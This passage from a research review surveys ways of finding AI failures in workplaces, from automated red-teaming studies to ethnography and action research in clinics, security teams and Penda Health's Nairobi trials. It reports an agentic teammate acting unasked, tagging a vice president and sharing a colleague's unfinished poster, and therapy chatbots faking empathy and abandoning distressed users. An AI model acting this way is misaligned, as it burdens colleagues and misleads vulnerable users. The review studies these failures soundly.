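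Zhang and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, for example by having software produce many variations of an expert's prompt. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes such a tool. Users write personas, which are descriptions of imagined people, and the software generates attacks to match. In the paper's tests, the automated version succeeded more often than earlier methods while keeping its prompts varied. Eleven industry practitioners also tried the interactive version. A hospital could use such a tool to generate hundreds of requests from an imagined night nurse. The requests would still reflect what the persona's author and the model believe about night nurses. They might also vary less than real nurses' requests, since the simulated patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues behaved far more uniformly than people did.

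### How instructions shape the findings

People also write the instructions for automated attackers, and Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They had a language model rewrite instructions from five real exercises with human testers to cover three areas of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For each area, they produced versions that named the harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. The same AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and directed them at five models. Another AI system judged the responses. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

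| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm, without one | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The averages in the first row combine different patterns. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, success fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

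The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. Both effects are modest, and the four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on how specifically the instructions named the harm. Feffer and colleagues varied the harm on purpose, but whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets they came from, so some other difference between those sets could explain the gap. The attackers were also AI agents, and a doctor might respond differently to the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns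 when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

They conclude that an exercise cannot show that a harm is absent if its instructions did not cover that harm. This seems right whatever the exact percentages, and it applies to people too. One red teamer at a social media company told Ren and colleagues that each team member monitored an assigned list of keywords, and that the team's discussions stayed within those lists and had no broader goal.

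### Obstacles inside organisations

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The sample is too small to show how common any practice is, and some of the pressures the interviewees described reflect Chinese regulation. But it includes people who had seen what their employers did with unwelcome findings.

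Most described testing that began after the product was built, sometimes just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. When the team testing the weather software found a flaw in its basic design, managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. The testers often had little authority to resist. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

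Other organisations tested for the minimum that regulators would accept. One outside expert received a government-backed list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Testing for minimum compliance can find no problems while leaving most possible harms unexamined.

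Ren and colleagues also found that subtle risks to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release. Few teams drew on research with users, and when asked whom they were protecting, testers gave vague answers such as teenagers or consumers. A survey by one interviewee's team suggested that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester can see that an alert is false, but the loss of trust comes later and may lead someone to ignore a true alert.

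Experts did not always make up for the absence of users. A company building an AI therapy service brought in psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires that worked well in clinics. When an AI system sent the questionnaires, users were often confused or dissatisfied, and the company had to shorten them. The psychologists' experience of how patients respond to a therapist did little to help them predict how users would respond to a chatbot.

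### Do professionals turn red teaming into workplace research?

The healthcare workshop has the strongest claim to being participatory research because its clinicians started from their own workflows, chose the tasks and judged the harm, which gave them a say in both the questions and the evidence. But they described their work from memory and imagined how AI might enter it, and Balazadeh and colleagues accept that the scenarios may not match how clinicians eventually use these systems.

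When participants could choose what to test, they tended to test AI as an adviser. Of the workshop's 32 prompts, 15 asked about treatment and only two concerned documentation. In the exercise by Chang and colleagues, 54 of the 376 prompts asked the model to summarise text or write a note, although the researchers say that healthcare organisations were mostly considering AI for this kind of administrative work. An AI scribe that omits a line from a letter is less interesting to attack, but a clinic may use a scribe dozens of times a day.

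The exercises also lacked the time pressure of clinical work. A tester's only task is to find errors, and one that takes 20 minutes to confirm still counts as a success, whereas a doctor with a full waiting room may have one minute for the same text. An exercise can therefore show that an expert can recognise a failure, but it provides little evidence of whether the same expert would notice it at work.

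Colleagues were also missing. A red-teaming session ends when someone grades the response, so it doesn't show what happens to the response afterward. A red team could have found the false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's summary, but not the distraction that led to it being left on file.

A wrong judgement also had no consequences for the tester or for a patient. People who are accountable for mistakes may check more carefully, or they may avoid the tool without telling their manager. It is hard to predict which they will do, and researchers can't find out from a session in a conference room.

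Organisers could add some of these conditions, for example by giving a nurse 20 letters to check in an hour, planting errors in three of them and interrupting her every few minutes. This would test vigilance better than an unhurried search for mistakes. To make the test realistic, though, they would need to know how many letters a nurse really checks in an hour, who interrupts her and what happens to a letter once she has approved it. They could ask her, but she may describe the official procedure, so they would also need to watch her work.

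## Observing professionals at work over months

Anthropologists developed ethnography to study communities by living among them, and other researchers later used the method in factories, offices and hospitals. In a study of AI at work, an ethnographer might sit beside a nurse as she checks her letters, on quiet days as well as busy ones. They don't need to suspect a particular failure in advance.

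### Access, field notes and cases

A researcher first needs the employer's permission, and employers have reasons to refuse, since an outsider may see confidential data or embarrassing mistakes. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational company's security operations centre, the team that monitors the company's network and investigates alerts. An internal advocate with enough standing to vouch for the students introduced them to colleagues. In the early weeks, copying the advocate into a message was often enough to get a request approved. Later, the analysts dealt with the students directly. Some researchers go further and join the team they are studying. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*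 (2026) describes a researcher who joined a chatbot's developers for 12 weeks.

The researcher keeps field notes on what people did, what they said and what was on the screen, usually marking interpretations as such. When several people observe, they need to look for the same things. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026), a study at a Norwegian bank and insurer with about 2,300 employees, used a shared protocol for its observation notes. The security team that Hahn and colleagues studied worked entirely remotely, so the student observers watched video meetings, shared screens and text messages, and missed the casual remarks that people make across a desk.

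Following a case means tracking one piece of work through everyone who handles it, such as tracking a letter from the consultation to the patient's file. The security team regularly had to find computers that had stopped reporting to the monitoring system. The students first watched an analyst do this and then did it themselves. They requested each device's status, matched it against internal databases and prepared emails to the owners. The steps were simple, but the records were scattered across several systems and often contradicted each other.

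Next comes coding, in which researchers attach short labels to passages in their notes and group the labels into themes. The two students coded their material separately and kept revising the list of labels until no new ones emerged. Some teams also measure how well coders agree. For the workplace interviews in *From Tool to Agent*, Lee and colleagues defined 102 codes and had a second person apply them to part of the material. They calculated Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

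kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa was 0.86. If they would have agreed on half the passages by chance, for example, that would mean they agreed on 93% of them. A high kappa shows that the definitions are clear, but two coders can still miss the same things.

Researchers also check their interpretations with the people they observed. Hahn and colleagues held debriefs after observations and demonstrated their tools every week or two, which gave analysts regular chances to correct the researchers. But participants may reject an accurate account because it is unflattering. If a manager denies that staff skip a check, for example, the researcher has to report the disagreement and explain which version the notes support.

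### What people do and what they say

Interviews can cover years of experience in an hour, and they are usually the only way to learn why someone did something. If a doctor pauses before approving a letter, an observer can't tell whether she is checking the dose or is distracted.

People leave things out of interviews, sometimes deliberately. *Configuration Work* (2025) notes that many workers conceal or play down their use of AI when asked, especially if their employer discourages it. An observer may see a chatbot open on the screen, although someone who wants to hide it can wait until the observer has left.

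People's answers also depend on the period they have in mind. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees described momentum and new capability when they talked about particular moments with AI. When they reflected on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Both accounts can be sincere, so a survey that asked only about particular moments, or only about work as a whole, could mislead the company.

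### Eighteen months with peer counsellors

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots in the role of therapist. They had long collaborated with an online platform where users book text conversations with peer counsellors trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. Some of the counsellors had begun to experiment with language models that could lead a session in their place.

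From May 2023 to October 2024, seven counsellors wrote system prompts for versions of GPT, Llama and Claude. They tested the prompts in 110 self-counselling sessions, taking the client's role themselves, and revised them as problems appeared. They also met online in weekly focus groups to discuss how the models behaved. The first author observed these meetings and gave no advice on the prompts. The analysis draws on 60 of the focus groups and not on the sessions, which stayed private. The researchers therefore observed the counsellors building and judging a chatbot, but their evidence about its behaviour came from the counsellors' reports.

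The length of the study mattered because the counsellors had spent months writing better prompts and the problems persisted. A single workshop could have shown that a chatbot lectures its clients, but a developer could have attributed that to a poor prompt.

The second source of evidence was a review by three licensed psychologists who had not worked on the prompts. The researchers took 27 public transcripts of sessions between real clients and human counsellors, gave a model the conversation up to a client's message, and had it write the next reply. This avoided exposing anyone in distress to an untested chatbot. However, the clients were responding to a human counsellor, so the simulated sessions can't show how they would have responded to the model.

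Coding produced 41 labels at first. Three of the researchers, including a clinical psychologist, compared and merged them into 15 violations under five themes.

| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their difficulties |
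| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or to feel; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving users who cannot spot errors exposed to them; mishandling crises; failing to recognise limits and refer; abandoning distressed users |

In one simulated session, a client who had spoken of rejection wrote that they felt lonely and depressed. The model apologised, said it could not provide the help the client needed, and suggested talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. A psychologist commented that the chatbot had responded to a fear of rejection with further rejection, and that it should have given the number of a crisis line and explained the limits of its training with compassion. The researchers labelled this violation abandonment and placed it under safety and crisis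 management. The psychologist tied it to Standard 2.01 of the American Psychological Association's code, on boundaries of competence, which requires psychologists to have the training a case needs or refer the client to someone who does.

An automated test might well have passed this reply, because the reply acknowledged the model's limits and recommended a professional. The psychologist objected to how the model handed the client over. A second psychologist wanted more than a phone number and said the chatbot would ideally have transferred the client directly to someone with more training. A developer could address the first objection by changing the model's replies, but addressing the second would require staff on call.

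In the self-counselling sessions, one counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about a female perpetrator as violations of the terms of service but did not flag a similar account of a male perpetrator. The same counsellor said the model made quite a few mistakes but they knew enough to redirect it. This worried Iftikhar and colleagues, since a client without training may not recognise poor care. Because the counsellors were correcting the chatbot while they tested it, their sessions may also have gone better than an ordinary user's would.

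The 15 violations do not all rest on the same kind of support. The researchers anticipated the exposure of less knowledgeable users rather than observed it, because no such users took part. Counting deceptive empathy as a violation depends partly on a view about what a model is. The participants accepted phrases such as "makes sense" from a human therapist but objected to them from a chatbot because, they argued, it has no self that could understand. Someone who rejects that argument could still accept that validating a client's false beliefs is harmful.

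The study has other limits. Developers have since replaced all the models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3. No real clients used the chatbots, and the counsellors wrote the prompts, so some failures may reflect the prompts and not the models. All the material came from one CBT platform, and the three psychologists lived in the same country. The study didn't compare the chatbots with human counsellors under the same framework, so it can't show that chatbots commit these violations more often than people do. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), Iftikhar accepts that human therapists are prone to the same risks but says the key difference is accountability, because professional boards can hold a therapist liable.

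### Workarounds and repair work in hospitals and clinics

Researchers were finding AI failures through fieldwork before chatbots became common. In one of the best-known examples, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in Thai clinics. The system checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

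Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The system's designers had set a minimum image quality to protect accuracy, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for falling below it. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease.

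Nurses responded with unofficial workarounds. Some spent time retaking or editing rejected images. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that others discouraged patients from taking part because a referral would be a hardship. A record of the system's results would not include patients whom a nurse had talked out of the test.

The internet connection caused another delay. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At one photograph per eye, uploading alone took two to three minutes per patient. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

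These findings are consistent with the system being accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reported that it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. Google kept working on the system and later reported that it had been used in more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The fieldwork identified problems that the company could address, for example by training nurses to judge borderline images themselves.

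In the Thai clinics, the trouble came when the system gave no result. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) examines a different system, Sepsis Watch, which gave results that people then had to make usable. Duke University's emergency department began using it in November 2018 (Experientia, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*) to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Sepsis Watch is not the sepsis model that missed 67% of cases. Elish's early fieldwork at Duke consisted of about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, and the whole study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023).

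Specialist nurses passed the system's warnings to doctors, some of whom responded with indifference or suspicion. When a doctor asked why a patient needed attention, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer except that an algorithm had flagged the case, as she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Sarro and her colleagues developed new routines, drawing on what they knew of the team's schedules and thinking about how to present a risk score to someone senior to them.

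Elish and Watkins call this repair work, which means mending the working relationships and routines that a new system disrupts. This work tends to go unrecorded because it succeeds. Researchers who compared patients' outcomes before and after the launch would credit any improvement to Sepsis Watch, and another hospital might buy the software without assigning nurses to do the same work. The Thai nurses faced a related problem with their status. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of images, and they hoped the AI system would back them up.

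### Language models in a security team

Generative AI also creates repair work. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of one organisation, describes the unseen effort needed to make a generative system usable, including preparing material before the system processes it.

Hahn and colleagues could observe this effort closely because the two students also built tools for the security team, whose 18 participants included its director. When an alert comes in, an analyst has to search the company's logs in a specialised query language, and one of the tools used a language model to draft these searches. The company's security vendor already offered an AI system for this, but it couldn't access some important logs and produced little beyond the examples in its online documentation.

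The students' first version had a similar weakness. They had given it examples from the vendor's website and one they had written themselves after investigating an alert about failed logins. Queries that didn't draw on the students' own example were worse. The tool also had no convenient way to take in an alert's details, so it filled fields in the query with generic or invented values. The analysts could have typed the details into each request, but didn't want to.

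This tool might have scored well on a benchmark, since a test request usually contains all the details the model needs. In the security team, those details were in a log on another screen. The students added a separate box for logs and asked analysts for examples from their own work. The analysts were too busy to provide any until the director told them to. They then used the tool more often and said it disrupted their work much less.

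A second tool drafted reports on the causes of an incident. The students wanted to use past reports as models, but the team rarely wrote formal ones except after severe incidents. A third tool helped with the computers that had stopped reporting. It would save much time only if it could query internal systems on its own, which the students' original agreement with the company did not cover. The students drafted a new proposal but did not get it approved during the study. Analysts still used the tool, but entered the data by hand.

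The analysts treated the models' output as a draft to check, and some kept using the tools after the students left. One new recruit started investigations with the incident-report tool and thought the tool could help train others. It might, but a recruit who starts with the model's explanation may fix on the wrong cause, and nobody tested for this. Hahn and colleagues did not compare the tools' performance in controlled trials, and the people who judged the tools' success had also built them.

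### Errors that colleagues absorb

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined group chats and shared documents and could act without being asked. A large technology company placed it in more than 20 teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics. The study relied on interviews rather than observation, but it covered long-standing teams doing their normal jobs.

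The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled, and when two versions of a document differed, it flagged the difference as an error. In one team, it left many such comments overnight. The next morning, developers followed the notifications and lost working time to problems that did not exist. Checking the agent's statements against the files might have found nothing wrong, because the documents did differ, but the developers knew that one version had replaced the other.

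The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it did not distinguish people in the organisation from people involved in the task. It posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster after she had told others that she couldn't wait to show it to them. It proposed meetings when people were debating productively, and someone then had to decline them. Each of these actions burdened colleagues. If they delete a comment or ignore a meeting without complaining, the company's records may contain only the agent's activity.

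Some attempts to contain these problems had side effects. The developers kept private conversations with the agent separate from its work in the group to protect confidentiality. Some users then found it less helpful because it could no longer use background they had given it in private. Other users moved sensitive discussions about hiring to channels the agent couldn't read, which left it with even less context.

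Users also disagreed about what counted as a failure. After an engineering lead told the agent in front of the team to stop talking, it sent him a direct message asking him to give such feedback privately, which impressed one participant. Another participant was alarmed when the agent privately criticised a colleague's sarcastic joke. One user called the agent a lifesaver, and some liked how it steered long exchanges out of crowded channels.

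These accounts depend on memory, and four of the 17 participants had used the agent for only a week. The developers were among the paper's authors, but they saw only the final insights and anonymised quotations from the interviews.

### Changes that take months to appear

Some failures develop too slowly to observe in a workshop or a week-long visit. At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, employees with AI tools took on tasks that had been other people's or that they would not have attempted before. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work running at once. Often, managers had not asked for any of this. Ye describes a cycle in which higher output raises expectations until the extra effort becomes the norm.

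A researcher who left in the first month might have reported only the excitement. The longer study is good evidence that the extra work accumulated, but weaker evidence that AI alone caused it, because the study had no similar company without AI for comparison. Ye also says that constant switching and less rest can impair judgement and increase errors, which is plausible, but the researchers' published accounts include no count of errors.

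### What can a single site establish?

A developer could fairly object that one security team and one company of 200 people prove very little about how often something happens.

A study at a single site can show how a feature of the system leads to a bad result under particular conditions. In Thailand, patients lost a day to travel because the system had a strict threshold for image quality, the clinics were poorly lit, and specialists were far away. A clinic elsewhere can check whether it has the same conditions without repeating the study. This explanation can also be tested, because it implies that clinics with good lighting should have far fewer rejected images. If they don't, the explanation is at least incomplete.

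When similar failures appear at different sites, they are less likely to be peculiar to one workplace. The vendor's query tool lacked the company's logs, and the agent in Qadri and colleagues' study lacked information about which documents were out of date. The products and jobs differed, but both tools failed because they lacked local knowledge that staff took for granted. Once fieldwork has defined a failure this clearly, someone can also count how often it occurs. For example, the teams could review a random sample of the agent's 11,000 responses and record how many relied on an outdated file.

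The reply has limits. Employers choose whether to admit researchers, and those with the worst problems may be the least willing, so not finding a failure at the sites that agree means little. Researchers can also mistake the cause of what they observe. The security team used the query tool more after the students added the box for logs, the analysts supplied better examples and the director took an interest. Any of these could have been the main reason. Finding out would have required making the changes one at a time and observing the effect of each.

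## Action research: changing the work and studying the result

Deliberate change is the core of action research, which the psychologist Kurt Lewin developed in the United States in the 1940s. He described a spiral in which people plan a step, take it, gather facts about its effect and use them to plan the next step. Researchers who studied computer systems in organisations later took up the method, and critics complained that some of their projects were hard to distinguish from consultancy. In 2004, Robert Davison, Maris Martinsons and Ned Kock set out principles for a stricter form called canonical action research. It requires an agreement between the researchers and the organisation, a repeated cycle, a theory of why the change should work, a change that addresses the problem, and reflection on what both sides have learned.

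### One cycle

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe keeps omitting repeat prescriptions from its letters. The cycle starts with diagnosis. Doctors, secretaries and a researcher read a batch of letters and notice that most omissions occur when the doctor mentions the prescription as the patient is leaving. Then they plan a change and decide how to judge it. They might ask doctors to state the next steps aloud before the patient stands up, and count the omissions in the next 200 letters.

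The intervention is a month of working this way. In the evaluation, the group compares the new count with the old one and looks for side effects, such as longer consultations. They then reflect on whether their explanation was right. If the scribe still drops the prescription when doctors state it clearly, the timing was not the cause, and the next cycle starts with a different diagnosis.

Some failures do not exist until the work changes, so researchers can find them by intervening but not by watching. A pop-up can't interrupt anyone until the clinic switches it on, and a remedy can cause problems of its own. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that stopped at diagnosis. An energy company hosted AI researchers for six weeks. Drawing on 16 group interviews, observations and internal documents, the researchers listed 41 possible uses of AI and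 built two demonstrations. The company learned which ideas depended on data it had not yet connected. But staff had not worked with the proposed systems, so the researchers could not observe how those systems failed in use.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records system that let clinicians ask a language model for advice on the patient they were seeing.

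Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians' use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Interviews suggested that clinicians often skipped it when a case seemed familiar, so they would get no help when they were confident but wrong. Some also complained that the model recommended drugs not available in Kenya.

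Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to check clinicians' notes without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version and its rollout from January to April 2025. The paper calls the project a quality improvement study, not action research, but it followed much the same cycle, and clinicians' feedback led to many of the revisions. However, staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, ran the study and analysed the results, so the ordinary clinicians were not full partners in the research.

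The system sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever a clinician fills in and moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still keep the original decision.

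Penda arrived at this design after several attempts that did not work:

| What went wrong | When Penda noticed | What Penda changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | Testing before launch | The system checks each field as the clinician leaves it |
| Acknowledging one red alert set off a check of unfinished notes, and often another red alert | Testing before launch | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
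| Gaps in the patient's history produced too many red alerts | Early testing | A more lenient threshold |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | Early testing | A green tick when there are no concerns |
| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Shadowing clinicians after launch | Faster code, with an average response under three seconds |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medication | During the rollout | Coaching to write notes during the visit |

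Before the launch, an observer might have seen clinicians explain the plan and then send the patient to the pharmacy, but would have had no reason to record that order. The order became a problem only when advice arrived afterwards and the clinician had to take back what they had just said. The slow responses did not show up in testing because they depended on how many people were using the tool.

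Finding failures in live care also has risks. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts, but these were not reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where AI Consult checked the notes but clinicians could not see its alerts. Penda received 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

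### How clinicians' behaviour changed

Penda also ran the checks for clinicians who could not see the alerts, so that it could compare them with clinicians who could. Its main measure was the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was red, the most serious warning. At first, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often missing the red ones or not acting on them.

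In March, Penda began to encourage use of the tool more actively. Colleagues at each clinic coached others, and managers told clinicians how their share of visits left in red ranked against their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The first check also came back red less often, falling from 45% of visits at the start to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, although they may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the share of visits left in red rose again towards the end.

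To measure errors, Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it.

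The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer in every 14 visits. Together, these two figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Rates this high may reflect a strict standard as well as poor care. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

The doctors also judged only the notes, without assessing the consultations themselves. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in what they did. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

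### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after the rollout study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial at Penda's 16 clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

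Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR republished by Michigan Public, calls this a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

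The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. Better decisions may therefore make little measurable difference to patients' health.

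The notes did improve again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. They also assessed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The physicians thought the clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified in only 28%.

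Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its clinicians during the earlier rollout. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts than before. The trial is probably a better guide than the rollout to the results another clinic would get if it installed the software with little encouragement. It may also understate the tool's effect, because some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024.

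### Workers who study their own use of AI

Penda could change its tool because it worked directly with the company that supplied its records system. Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot at work can't change it, so they have to adapt their work instead. *Configuration Work* examines this adaptation in a studio at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, where groups of eight "co-inquirers" meet regularly to study how they use language models.

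The researchers planned four groups: two of master's students, one of mid-career artists and cultural producers, and one of mid-career civil servants. Each group follows a protocol lasting about seven months. The published findings come mainly from the first group, who were final-year master's students with internships, consulting projects or research jobs, not established professionals. The studio was outside their workplaces, which made it easier to talk about uses of AI that an employer had not approved.

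Between meetings, participants annotated their past conversations, gave the same prompt to several models and drew diagrams of how a piece of work had gone. The first group donated more than 600 conversations. The researchers also had 30 hours of recorded meetings, eight hours of interviews and 400 pages of participants' notes.

They call the effort of making a general system usable for a particular job "configuration work", and describe four consequences. One is that people have to split their work into units the system can handle. Alice, a legal intern, had thought of one piece of legal reasoning as a single task, but got proper results only when she took it step by step. Camille, who worked in litigation, found that legal work that builds on earlier versions over a long period did not divide well.

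Another consequence is clutter, the added work of writing prompts, checking answers and correcting them. Participants couldn't turn this effort into a skill, because better prompts did not reliably produce better answers. Tobias liked to tell the model that a request was very important for his work. He didn't know whether this helped, but it let him feel he had tried hard enough.

Over time, participants adjusted to the system's limits. They stopped treating it as a fellow expert and compared it to an intern who never learns. Some found uses that suited it. Charlotte, for example, asked it for a script before phone calls in English, her second language. She rarely read from the script but felt calmer having it.

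The last consequence is a loss of satisfying work. Constance, an economist, came to use a model for all her coding and felt like "just an interface for code that's already been written". Guillaume said that tasks he hadn't found boring before became boring when he did them with a language model. An employer could miss these failures, since the code may run and workers may meet their deadlines.

The studio covers only part of an action research cycle. Its exercises changed how participants used AI, but the researchers did not introduce a remedy in a workplace and measure its effect. The evidence comes from eight paid participants, all students at an elite university. Examining every prompt for months may also have made using AI seem more laborious than it otherwise would. The researchers checked their interpretations by asking participants to annotate draft texts and then meeting with them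 to discuss any disagreements.

Eight staff of a university English-language programme did complete a cycle of action research, between January 2025 and April 2026. Patent, Lind and colleagues (2026) call it practitioner action research in *English language program professionals negotiating Generative AI*. The paper also has eight authors, so the participants appear to have studied themselves. They discussed practical problems with AI, the risk of losing skills, and what the technology meant for their professional identity. They developed shared commitments to be open about using AI, to treat checking its output as a professional responsibility, and not to tie themselves to one product.

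Their own habits still ranged from systematic use of AI to persistent resistance, so colleagues can agree on rules for AI without agreeing on whether to use it. The study's three recorded meetings and four journals can show how the group's thinking developed, but not whether their commitment to checking caught more errors.

### A firm that did not complete a cycle

Action research depends on the employer more than observation does, because the employer has to approve each change. CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, describes a project in which its research partner, the Institute for the Future of Work, tried to run a cycle at a large company. The company, which the researchers call LargeCo, was using or considering at least ten AI tools. The project focused on one, a writing assistant that the company had introduced to one team in early 2024.

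LargeCo formed a working group of senior leaders and colleagues from technology, human resources and sales. Its main advocate for the research left partway through, and the Institute could not establish meaningful contact with the successor. The researchers then turned the project into an observational case study.

LargeCo had also removed questions about autonomy, mastery and job demands from the researchers' survey because it considered them irrelevant and worried that a longer survey would lower the response rate. The assistant's supplier ran its own survey, with statements such as "[It] makes my work more enjoyable". The shortened independent survey still revealed problems. One employee said the assistant had created a lot of administrative work. An experienced employee could remove the assistant's errors only because they had spent many years drafting such documents from scratch.

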